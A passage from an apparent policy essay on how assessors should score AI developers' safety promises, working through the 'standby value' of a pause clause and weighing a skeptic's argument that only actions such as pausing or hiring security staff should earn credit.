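But if A rewrites the clause on July 1 so that it adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of a pause, the assessor has to rescore the second half of the year. The clause's standby value for those six months falls from 4 points to 0.8. If tests in June had shown a 50 percent chance that A's next model would cross the threshold by December, instead of the expected 5 percent, the original clause would have been worth 40 points for the same period, and the rewrite would have cut that to 8. The public would then lose ten times as much from the rewrite as it does when the chance is 5 percent, and the assessor should mark A down accordingly.

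### Should only actions count?

A skeptic could say that all this is guesswork and that assessors should credit only what companies do. Outsiders can check whether a developer hired security staff, ran its tests or stopped a training run, but not whether it would have paused under conditions that never arose. Giving points for promises will also encourage companies to make more of them. SaferAI's results lend this view some support. For 16 of its 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. (They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of one such company, G42, which came third overall.) The pauses of 2026 also weaken the case for crediting promises, since most of those pauses happened without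 one.

The skeptic is right that actions are better evidence. But if pausing earns the points, a developer that neglects its safeguards and has to stop will score better than one that was ready, which is the mistake the voters made. The assessor would at least have to credit preparation too. In the example, crediting preparation would capture most of the incentive effect without guessing how A would behave in an emergency, although the assessor would still have to judge how much of the preparation was due to the clause.

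Ignoring standby value does little harm when the promise is weak. In the example, a clause that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a pause has a standby value of only 1.6. The disagreement matters more when a developer has made its promise hard to break, perhaps by giving outside inspectors the power to stop a training run. The skeptic can credit this too, since handing over that power is an action. But to decide how many points it deserves, the skeptic would have to estimate how likely the inspectors are to need the power and to use it, which is an estimate of standby value.
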